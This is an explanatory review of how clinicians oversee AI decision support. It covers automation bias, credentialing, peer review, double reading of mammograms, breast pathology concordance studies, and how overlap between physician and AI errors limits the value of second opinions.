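# Human oversight and second opinions when clinicians use AI decision support

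## AI advice in diagnosis and the checks medicine already has

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk score or treatment suggestion, while the clinician makes the decision. Hospitals use it to read scans, flag patients who may be deteriorating and answer clinical questions in ordinary prose. The software makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, meaning a person with the knowledge, time and authority to notice an error and overrule it. In diagnosis, that person is usually the clinician who received the advice.

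Medicine had ways of catching clinicians' mistakes long before AI decision support. Doctors train under supervision, hold licences, ask colleagues for second opinions and review one another's past cases. These checks developed around clinicians who made diagnoses using their own knowledge. A clinician who diagnoses with AI's help is in a different position, especially if they are too inexperienced to tell good advice from bad.

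### A consultation with AI advice

A junior doctor in an emergency department might see a 60-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. The doctor takes a history, examines her, orders blood tests and a chest scan, and perhaps suspects pneumonia. Image-reading software may then outline a spot on the scan, and the record system may show a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor may also type a summary of the case into a chatbot and ask what else could explain it. The doctor accepts, rejects or revises the software's output, then writes a diagnosis in the record, signs it and starts treatment. A colleague who opens the record the next morning sees one diagnosis under one name, and may be unable to tell how much of it came from the software.

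The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter" on what the software produces. The arrangement works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, and the agency notes that they do not always do so. Reviewers also tend to have little insight into how the software reached its conclusion.

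### Image readers, risk scores and LLM assistants

AI products that read medical images give their advice on the image itself. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, classifies these products by how much information they provide. A detection device marks a region that may be abnormal, such as a possible nodule on a lung scan, and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. A diagnostic device also estimates how likely disease is, or specifies its type, severity or stage. One product can do both, marking each nodule and attaching a probability of cancer. Triage devices only flag patients and move them up the queue, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a guide for people who prepare device applications. With any of these devices, an unmarked image is also a kind of advice, since a clinician may take the absence of a mark to mean that there is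 nothing to find.

A risk score is a number or alert that software computes from a patient's data, often without anyone requesting it. It is hard to check at the bedside. If the screen shows a 30% risk of sepsis and the patient stays well, the true risk could have been 30% or 5%. Only a count of outcomes over many patients can show whether the scores are accurate, but clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

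The newest kind of AI decision support is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system, like those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on text and answers questions in prose. The clinician describes the case and receives a list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons and often with a recommended next step. The reply can look much like a consultant's letter. A regulator can test an image reader for lung nodules on its one task, whereas an LLM assistant accepts almost any question.

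These differences matter for oversight because they change how much effort it takes to check the advice. Sánchez argues that a clinician can easily verify a mark on an image by looking at the marked region, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis independently. If that is right, the clinicians who most need the LLM's help are the least able to check it. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that fits the existing trials, and none of the trials in the review tested it.

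### What each professional check tests

Several of medicine's checks assess the clinician. In training, a senior clinician watches a junior one work, corrects individual decisions and allows more independence as the junior shows skill. A public authority licenses clinicians to practise. A hospital then confirms a clinician's qualifications (credentialing) and permits that clinician to do specified work (privileging). A surgeon may hold privileges for hernia repair but not for heart surgery.

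The Joint Commission's *Medical Staff (MS)* (2018), a chapter of its accreditation manual for American hospitals, requires a hospital to verify the current licence, relevant training and current competence of anyone applying for privileges, from the original source where it can, partly to guard against forged documents. Colleagues who know the applicant's work must vouch in writing for medical knowledge, technical skill and clinical judgement, among other things. Privileges expire after two years at most unless the hospital renews them. The Joint Commission (2025) has since reworked its accreditation programme for 2026, so the wording may have changed. Federally funded American health centres follow similar rules. Under HRSA's *Clinical Staffing*, a compliance manual from the agency that oversees them, a centre judges a new clinician's competence by training, education and, where available,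 references, and at renewal by peer review or something comparable.

Other checks test a single decision. A second opinion is a judgement on the same case by another person or system, sought to confirm or correct the first. It carries most weight when it is an independent reading, in which the second judge forms a view before seeing anyone else's answer. Double reading makes this routine. Two readers interpret the same image, and disagreements go to a third reader or a discussion. It is standard practice in Swedish breast screening. Double reading covers every image in the programme, while a second opinion is usually given only when somebody has enough doubt to ask for one.

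Human oversight and second opinions work only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. Error overlap is the share of cases on which both are wrong. If two radiologists misread the same 10 scans out of 100, the second reading catches none of those errors.

In peer review, colleagues go through a clinician's past cases and look for patterns that no single case would reveal. American hospitals do this continuously, in a process called ongoing professional practice evaluation. The Joint Commission (2024) lists several ways to gather the data, including chart review, direct observation and monitoring of the tests and treatments a clinician orders. The hospital uses the results to continue, limit or revoke privileges. When questions come up, or when a new clinician has the right credentials but no track record at the hospital, the medical staff can run a focused evaluation of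 one part of the clinician's work.

None of these checks catches every error, and all of them predate AI advice.

### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt that clinicians will reliably filter AI output comes from aviation. As flight computers took over fuel planning, navigation and fault detection, psychologists working with NASA asked whether the machines were creating new errors while removing old ones. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied that name to the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People with this bias tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, even when other evidence contradicts it.

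Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor treats a patient for sepsis because an alert fired, although the examination suggests a different diagnosis.

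*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever something called for a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

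| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen each time. This happened even though the group underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 82% when it was 94%.

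The bottom row of the table shows that the aid improved performance overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong, although the aided students lost part of the gain on the dozen events where it failed. A hospital that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helps, but would miss the new errors. The sizes of these effects should not be applied to medicine, because the participants were students using a joystick with nothing at stake, and they had a perfect instrument to check against, which a doctor at the bedside seldom has.

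Professionals make the same errors. Researchers have documented both forms in airline pilots, and in two-person crews as well as in people working alone, so adding a second person does not eliminate them. Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability helps by varying how far pilots would have to answer for their performance in simulated flights, and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of their assigned condition, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found that pattern only after the fact, and it may mean only that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. Requiring a clinician to sign a diagnosis seems closer to the external accountability that had no clear effect.

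Medical researchers have adopted the seeded-error experiment, inserting wrong AI advice to see whether clinicians catch it. They often use vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing diagnosis. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both commission errors, when prescribing software gave false alerts, and omission errors, when it failed to give true ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. If so, omission errors would be the more worrying of the two in screening, where nearly every case is normal and the purpose is to find the few that are not.

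### Reliance and calibration

Clinicians can err by following wrong advice from the software (over-reliance, or automation bias) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). A doctor who always ignores the software avoids over-reliance but gets no benefit from it. Good oversight therefore means judging whether the advice is right in each case, rather than being suspicious of all of it.

What a clinician does with a doubtful case depends heavily on confidence. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a judge is and how often that judge is right: among the diagnoses a well-calibrated doctor is 80% sure of, about 80% are correct. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, a 2026 study of overconfidence, uses a simple index of the gap:

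bias = mean confidence − mean accuracy

A doctor who averages 80% confidence over ten cases but gets six of them right scores 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, where a positive score means overconfidence. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links overconfidence to ordering fewer tests and warns that it may lead doctors to stop considering alternatives too early, while needless doubt about a correct diagnosis can lead to unnecessary tests.

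An average can hide whether doctors know which of their diagnoses are likely to be wrong. A doctor who feels 70% sure of every diagnosis and is right 70% of the time has an index of zero, but has no idea which cases to take to a colleague. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* treats the capacity to discriminate between one's own correct and incorrect decisions as a separate ability, and notes that confidence can affect whether a person seeks a second opinion. AI advice could damage that ability without making anyone less accurate. If a fluent answer makes a junior doctor surer of right and wrong diagnoses alike, the doctor no longer feels the doubt that used to prompt them to ask a colleague.

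### How AI advice could weaken the checks

Hospitals have been able to read a credential as evidence of what a clinician can do unaided, because the training, references and case records behind it came from people working without AI. Once a clinician uses decision support every day, the record that peer reviewers examine reflects the work of the clinician and the software together, and a good record may be due mostly to the software. The clinician's own skill may also decline after the hospital has certified it. Losing an ability through disuse after a machine takes over part of the work is called deskilling, and AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency at reading scans without the algorithm.

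A second opinion is meant to be independent of the first. It is not independent if the second doctor consults the same software, or reads the first doctor's AI-assisted note before seeing the patient, and any agreement between the two doctors may then reflect a single judgement.

Supervision is a less reliable check when junior doctors use an LLM assistant. Senior doctors have long judged juniors partly by their work, and a thin list of possible diagnoses or a muddled explanation showed that someone needed help. With an LLM, a junior with little skill can produce an answer that looks like an expert's and may even be correct. The supervisor can no longer infer from a well-argued answer that the junior could have reached it alone or would notice if it were wrong. Juniors may also overestimate their own ability in the same way.

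Do training, credentials, second opinions and review by colleagues still catch a wrong diagnosis when an AI system helped make it? Where they do not, what has to change?

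## What records show about training, credentials and second opinions without AI

To tell whether AI advice weakens medicine's checks, we need to know how well those checks worked before AI. The best evidence comes from pathology and breast screening, where a second doctor can look at the same slide or image as the first. Evidence on bedside diagnosis is harder to interpret because symptoms and test results have often changed by the time the second doctor sees the patient.

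### Second opinions on referred patients

In 2017 Mayo Clinic announced that as many as 88% of patients who came for a second opinion went home with a new or refined diagnosis. The figure comes from *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017). The study used the records of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to Mayo in 2009 and 2010, and compared the diagnosis on referral with the final one.

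The two diagnoses matched in 36 patients (12%) and were distinctly different in 62 (21%). For the other 188 (66%), Mayo's doctors had refined the first diagnosis or defined it better. Those patients account for most of the 88%, and it would be wrong to count them all as errors. If a family doctor refers someone with "joint pain, probably inflammatory" and a specialist diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis, the second opinion was useful even though the first was not wrong. The 21% is closer to an error rate, but the comparison treats the final diagnosis as the right one, and Mayo's doctors reached it later in the illness, when they had more information.

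Referral clinics also see an unusually high share of difficult cases, because primary care doctors deal with most illness themselves and send on the cases they cannot work out. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 15% of the 173 patients had any diagnosis when they were referred. By contrast, *Agreement between referral information and discharge diagnoses* covers 1,854 routine, planned referrals to Norwegian hospitals, many of them for recognisable conditions such as hip arthritis or psoriasis. The referral and discharge diagnoses agreed in 92.9% of them, counting some vague or badly worded referrals as agreement.

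Agreement varies just as much within one specialty. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* reports that the second diagnosis matched the first surgeon's in 53% of 485 patients, while *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review, cites another study in which the figure was 96%. None of these numbers is a general error rate for first diagnoses, because each depends on which patients were sent for a second opinion and why.

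All of these studies also leave out patients whose doctors were wrong but saw no reason to ask anyone else. James Naessens, who led the Mayo research, said in Mayo Clinic's announcement that he was troubled partly by "the patients we assume are not being referred at all".

### Disagreement between pathologists

Researchers can avoid the problem of selection by giving many doctors the same cases. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) did this with 115 pathologists from eight American states in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. Each pathologist read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case, without seeing anyone else's answer. Together they produced 6,900 readings of 240 cases. Three specialists had already read all 240 cases independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

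The pathologists sorted the biopsies into four categories of increasing seriousness. Benign tissue without atypia needs little further attention. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive cancer they have spread beyond them.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Read as more serious | Read as less serious | Specialists' own first readings agreed |
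|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | does not apply | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | does not apply | 4% | 97% |

The pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time. They nearly always recognised invasive cancer, but they disagreed with the specialists on atypia more than half the time. A woman whose atypia is misread as DCIS may have surgery or radiation she does not need, and one whose atypia is misread as benign may miss closer monitoring.

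The researchers chose many difficult cases, so the 75.3% agreement is lower than it would be in a hospital. When they adjusted the results to the mix of biopsies in ordinary practice, the expected disagreement on a single slide fell to about 8%, The ASCO Post reported. The reference diagnosis is also an opinion, although a careful one. All three specialists agreed on only 75% of the cases before they met, and Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

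The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the reference diagnosis on 82% of the readings for which they wanted no second opinion, and on 63% of those for which they did. But they wanted no second opinion on most slides, so those slides still accounted for about 800 of the study's 1,706 misreadings. If colleagues had reviewed only the slides for which the first pathologist wanted a second opinion, they would have missed nearly half of the errors.

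### Which cases should get a second opinion

In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used the same 6,900 readings to work out what second opinions would have changed. For each slide, a computer combined the answers of every possible set of three pathologists. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading decided the diagnosis, unless all three differed, in which case the middle one counted. The researchers compared 12 rules for deciding which cases would get a second reading. The table gives the main results.

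| Rule for second opinions | Misclassified biopsies |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only when the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| When the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Every case | 18.1% |
| Every case, with only high-volume pathologists reading | 14.3% |

Getting a second opinion on every case reduced misclassifications by about a quarter. Getting one only for invasive cancer made no statistically significant difference, because pathologists seldom disagree about that diagnosis. About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have second-opinion policies, and most of those require a second review when the diagnosis is invasive cancer. That review may still be worthwhile because the treatment can be drastic.

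The rule that relied on the first pathologist's own doubts and laboratory policy did almost as well as a second reading of every slide, even though doubt failed to flag some errors. This was because extra readings corrected more errors on slides the first pathologist found hard than on those they found easy, although the easy slides also benefited.

No rule for second readings brought the misclassification rate for atypia below 34%. When every case got a second reading, the first two pathologists disagreed on 55.9% of the atypia slides. Three readers together often failed to reach the reference diagnosis because their errors overlapped so much.

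The gain would be smaller in ordinary practice, since most biopsies are easier to diagnose than those in the test. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology*, a decision analysis based on the same pathologists, estimates that 92.2% of American breast biopsies get a diagnosis that matches the experts' without a second opinion, and that 95.1% would if every biopsy got one. That is about 29 more matching diagnoses for every 1,000 women. But the simulation assumed that the second pathologist had not seen the first one's diagnosis, and in working laboratories the second pathologist often has.

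### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides a very large record of second readings in real patients. In many European programmes, two readers check every mammogram. American programmes rarely do this, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from NIHR, Britain's health research funder. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Programmes differ in how they handle disagreements between the two readers, and this matters as much as the second reading itself.

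*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch region where the screening programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted her recalled, with no arbitration. The first reader's decisions alone would have led to 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. The other 530 added recalls were false alarms, between six and seven for each extra cancer found.

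English breast screening centres use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group discussion settles disagreements between the first two readers. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) followed 805,206 women through 33 of these centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and recalling every woman either reader picked out would have raised that to 6.19%. With arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. Only the second reader spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres found.

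Arbitration therefore let the English programme find more cancers and recall fewer women. The comparison may make arbitration look slightly better than it was, because women cleared at arbitration had no further tests, so any cancers the arbiters wrongly dismissed would not be in the count of cancers found at screening.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pool older studies of programmes that settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Double reading raised detection from an estimated 460 to 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms and cut interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, from 220 to 172. The drop in interval cancers suggests that some of the extra cancers detected would soon have caused symptoms. The evidence on recalls was too uncertain to show whether they rose or fell. No study showed whether double reading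 saves lives. When the panel voted on the size of the benefit, ten members called it small and nine moderate.

Part of the hesitation is about the kind of cancers the second reader finds. In England, these were smaller, less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes and more often DCIS. Finding them early may spare a woman harsher treatment later. But some would never have harmed her, so finding them is overdiagnosis and any treatment is unnecessary. It is harder to show that second reading benefits patients than to count the errors it corrects.

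### Training, credentials and case volume

The breast studies excluded residents and fellows, so all 115 pathologists were in practice. A hospital that checked only whether a pathologist had finished training would have rated them all the same. Board certification, which a specialist earns by completing training and passing examinations, covers a whole field, so it cannot show how well someone reads one difficult kind of slide.

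The number of breast cases that a pathologist read each week was a better guide. In the 2015 study, Elmore and colleagues found that pathologists who read fewer than five a week agreed with the reference diagnosis 72% of the time, while those who read 20 or more agreed 80% of the time. Pathologists with a reputation for expertise or a fellowship in breast pathology agreed 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance. Pathologists in academic hospitals and larger practices also agreed with the reference diagnosis more often. The researchers describe all these differences as small. The study also cannot show that reading more slides makes a pathologist better, since colleagues may send more breast cases to someone who is already good at them.

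Specialist training seems to help when it matches the task. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared second-opinion strategies for skin biopsies read by general pathologists or specialists in skin. Misclassification was highest when general pathologists read alone.

Breast screening programmes set minimum reading volumes. English readers must complete extensive training and examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while each of the Dutch radiologists in Coolen's study read at least 10,000. American federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require 960 over two years, about a tenth of the English minimum. A volume rule is an unusually specific credential because it is tied to one task, and a reader who stops doing that task loses it. The rule counts mammograms read but does not test whether the readings were right.

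Supervisors use a less formal process to decide when a trainee can work alone. They start by re-reading every slide and move in steps towards waiting for the trainee to come to them. They base each step on a fairly small sample of cases. If one trainee misreads 8% of routine biopsies and another misreads 4%, a supervisor who re-reads 50 slides from each would expect to find about four errors from the first and two from the second. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. The supervisor also has to judge how the trainee reasons and whether they ask for help at the right moments.

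Experience affects how much a second reader can add. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, compared two years at a Scottish centre that double-reads all its mammograms, one with an experienced team and a later one with more inexperienced readers. Disagreements rose from 36 in 4,654 mammograms (under 1%) to 92 in 3,738 (2.5%). Two years at one centre are weak evidence, but the European Commission's panel also noted that double reading brings more benefit when the readers are not highly experienced. A second opinion can partly make up for a weak credential if someone is available to settle the extra disagreements.

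### Peer review and the first reader's influence

In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme, a radiologist who opens a patient's old scan to compare it with a new one also scores the old report. This takes little time and covers ordinary cases as well as those that led to a complaint. However, the reviewer usually has the first radiologist's report at hand when reading the old scan.

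Re-reading images reveals errors. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study by Whorms and colleagues in which specialists at a cancer centre re-read breast images from other hospitals and disagreed with 16% of the original reports. The new reading changed the patient's care in 7% of cases and found additional cancers in 4%. These patients had come to a cancer centre, so the rates are likely to be higher than in routine work.

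Reviewers also have to decide which disagreements matter, and their judgments differ, so a peer review score depends partly on who the reviewer is. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, a Canadian study, examined 93 randomly selected cases in which a second hospital had reviewed the pathology. Ten (11%) contained a discrepancy that cancer doctors agreed would have a medium or high impact on treatment. But the doctors often rated the same discrepancy differently. Agreement between the two medical oncologists was 0.36, and between the two radiation oncologists 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

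A reviewer who knows the first answer also tends to agree with it. When a doctor reads a colleague's conclusion before looking at the image and then makes the same mistake, radiologists call it an alliterative error. The best measurement of this effect comes from double reading rather than from peer review. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The centres' software could hide the first reader's decision from the second, and it did so for about a third of the women.

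Among women at their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time if they could not. When the first reader had cleared the woman, second readers wanted a recall about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of women. Second readers would already expect a normal result and learn little from a "no recall", whereas a recall would draw their attention to a particular woman.

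Even a difference of five percentage points matters in a programme with arbitration. If the second reader goes along with an unnecessary recall, there is usually no disagreement to settle, so no third person looks at the mammogram and the mistake bypasses the step most likely to catch it.

The study was not a randomised trial, and the centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second may have differed in other ways. First readers at those centres also recalled slightly fewer women, although they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres found about as many cancers whether or not second readers could see the first decision, but a somewhat larger share of the recalled women had cancer when they could not (22.1% against 20.6%). Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study of a programme without arbitration. Screening in that study caught 83% of cancers when the second reader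 could not see the first decision and 76% when they could, though hiding the decision also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

None of these studies tested reviewers who score a colleague's signed report months later. Such reviewers might be less easily swayed because they are looking for mistakes, or more easily swayed because they have a full written argument in front of them and agreeing with a colleague is easier than accusing one of an error.

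### Feedback, volume, independence and settling disagreement

A credential based on volume is worth more if clinicians find out when they were wrong. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year without learning which cancers they missed may simply become faster and more confident. Screening programmes can provide this feedback because they can follow the women they cleared. In the Dutch region, Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers, alongside the 704 found at screening. Two experienced readers working independently had missed about one in five of the cancers that came to light within two years. Some of the missed cancers were probably too small to see at the time, but readers can learn from the others. Emergency doctors seldom get this feedback, since a misdiagnosed patient may go to a ward, to another hospital or home.

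An independent second opinion is easier to arrange for a slide or an image than for a patient. In the pathology studies, about half of the pathologists said they typically hid their own diagnosis from the colleague they asked for a second opinion, which takes no extra work. Reading an image twice is also cheap. A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went on the radiologists. On a ward, a second doctor has to take the history and examine the patient again, and ignore the notes until the end. Few hospitals can do this for more than a handful of patients, and the second doctor usually starts from what the first one wrote.

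A disagreement is only useful if somebody has to act on it. In the Dutch programme, the mammographers who take the images also note whether they would recall the woman, although they are the most junior observers and not official readers. If a mammographer wanted a recall and both radiologists had cleared the woman, a supervising radiologist looked at the images again. This rule led to 22 extra recalls and found six cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected at that screening. The radiologists had cleared these women even though they could see the mammographers' notes.

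Junior doctors in an emergency department rarely work under these conditions. They see a different problem in each room, often don't learn what happened to the patient, and get second opinions from a senior doctor who has already read their note. If the two disagree, they usually go with the senior doctor's view, whether or not it is right.

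## When a second opinion catches an error

When a doctor disagrees with an AI system, often nobody at the bedside knows which is right, just as when a senior doctor overrules a junior one. But researchers can review many cases with known answers and count how often a second opinion corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. These counts show that the value of AI advice depends on more than the AI's accuracy.

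### Four groups of cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI system separately diagnose the same patients, and the true diagnoses later become known. Each case then belongs to one of four groups: both were right, both were wrong, only the clinician was wrong, or only the AI was wrong.

Now the clinician sees the AI's answer and may change the diagnosis. If both were right, the advice changes nothing. If both were wrong, the advice contains nothing to correct the error with. The other two groups decide whether the advice helps. When only the clinician was wrong, the clinician accepts the right correction in some fraction of cases, *a*. When only the AI was wrong, the clinician abandons a right answer in some fraction of cases, *b*. The error rate after the advice is therefore

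final error = clinician's error − *a* × P(only clinician wrong) + *b* × P(only AI wrong)

where P stands for a share of all cases. Over-reliance is a high *b*, and under-reliance is a low *a*.

The formula assumes that the clinician had an answer before seeing the AI's. It also assumes that wrong advice never leads a mistaken clinician to the right diagnosis, although such advice could occasionally prompt a useful second look.

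### A worked example

Take a clinician who errs in 20% of cases and an AI system that errs in 10%, with both wrong in 6%. Then only the clinician is wrong in 14% of cases, and only the AI in 4%. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3, the final error is

20 − (0.7 × 14) + (0.3 × 4) = 20 − 9.8 + 1.2 = 11.4%

The advice removed nearly half of the clinician's errors, but the clinician still erred in 11.4% of cases, while the AI alone would have erred in 10%. The clinician rightly overruled the AI in 2.8% of cases and wrongly overruled it in 4.2%, which accounts for the 1.4-point difference. A clinician with AI advice makes fewer errors than the AI alone only when the clinician overrules it rightly more often than wrongly.

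If the errors were independent, the clinician and the AI would both be wrong in 2% of cases (20% of 10%). Only the clinician would be wrong in 18%, and only the AI in 8%. The final error rate would be 20 − 12.6 + 2.4 = 9.8%, slightly lower than the AI's 10% alone.

A novice is likely to accept most advice, right or wrong. The last row of the table gives the result for a clinician with the same 20% error rate but an *a* of 0.95 and a *b* of 0.9.

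| Share of all cases | Overlapping errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76% | 72% |
| Only the clinician wrong | 14% | 18% |
| Only the AI wrong | 4% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 2% |
| Final error, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| Final error, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.9 | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The clinician who accepts nearly everything has a final error rate close to the AI's own 10% in both columns. If the two error rates stay fixed, each extra percentage point of overlap adds *a* − *b* points to the final error. That difference is 0.4 for the first clinician and 0.05 for the second. An AI that makes different mistakes from the clinician's therefore adds little benefit unless the clinician can tell good advice from bad.

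A real novice would also make more mistakes without the AI. Suppose the novice alone errs in 30% of cases, including 8% in which the AI is also wrong. The final error rate is then 30 − 20.9 + 1.8 = 10.9%, slightly below the more discerning clinician's 11.4%. A hospital that compared only final error rates would see no reason to worry about the novice.

The problem appears when the AI becomes less accurate, perhaps because the hospital starts using it on patients unlike those in its training data. If the AI errs in 30% of cases, independently of both clinicians, the discerning clinician's final error rate is 17.4%. The novice's is about 29%, because the novice's earlier good results depended on the AI's accuracy.

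All these values are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after AI advice in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the physician. If the AI was also wrong in some of those cases, *a* is higher than these rates. Some physicians also changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, which is what experiments with deliberately wrong advice measure.

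### Pooling independent diagnoses

Researchers can keep clinicians from swaying one another by collecting their answers separately and combining them by computer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, did this with mammograms, using voting rules such as a simple majority. The combined decisions recalled more of the women who had cancer than single radiologists did. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combined lists of diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual physicians, even when only two physicians contributed. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields, so a second independent opinion can sometimes help more than specialist training.

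Pooling does not always beat the best member of the group. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) examined when it does in breast and skin cancer diagnosis. The main condition was that the doctors had similar accuracy. When their abilities differed too much, relying on the best diagnostician gave better results, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, which drew on more than 20,000 diagnoses.

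The four groups help explain this finding and why it is awkward for novices. In the example above, the novice alone is wrong in 22% of cases and the AI alone in 2%. Even a novice who never abandoned a right answer would have to accept more than 91% of the AI's correct corrections to do better than the AI. The novice has so few AI errors to catch that rejecting a few correct suggestions cancels out the benefit. Kurvers studied only human doctors, so applying the result to a doctor and an AI system is an extrapolation, but the arithmetic is the same.

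One way to settle a disagreement between two judges is to take the more confident one's answer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by pairing people who had never met. The method generally worked, but on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member of the pair. Confidence followed the answer most people would give, whether or not it was correct. The task was perceptual, not medical, but a disease that usually looks like something else is the medical equivalent of a question most people get wrong, and two confident doctors offer little protection against misdiagnosing it.

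People make some of the same mistakes even when they work separately. Three independent readers who are each right 67.8% of the time would reach the right majority verdict in 75.6% of cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, grouped participants who had worked without AI, and who had that same average accuracy, into committees. The committees were right only 70.5% of the time, so shared mistakes removed about two-thirds of the gain expected from independent readers.

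### How far clinicians and LLMs make the same mistakes

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues made the largest comparison of physicians' errors with those of LLMs. They took 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where clinicians practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 answers from physicians, more than half of whom were still in residency. They then asked each of five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses for each case.

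Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the LLMs did so in 34% to 54%. But when an LLM missed the diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. For the LLM with the fewest misses, the published percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| Correct diagnosis | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Listed by both | 41% |
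| Missed only by the physician | 25% |
| Missed only by the LLM | 10% |
| Missed by both | 24% |

If the errors were independent, the last row would be about 17%. Physicians and LLMs therefore missed the same cases more often than chance would predict, although their errors were far from identical. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the physicians, because they could submit a single diagnosis while the LLMs always gave five.

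A computer then merged the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Adding one physician to any of the LLMs improved accuracy, even though most of the LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. Adding either of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

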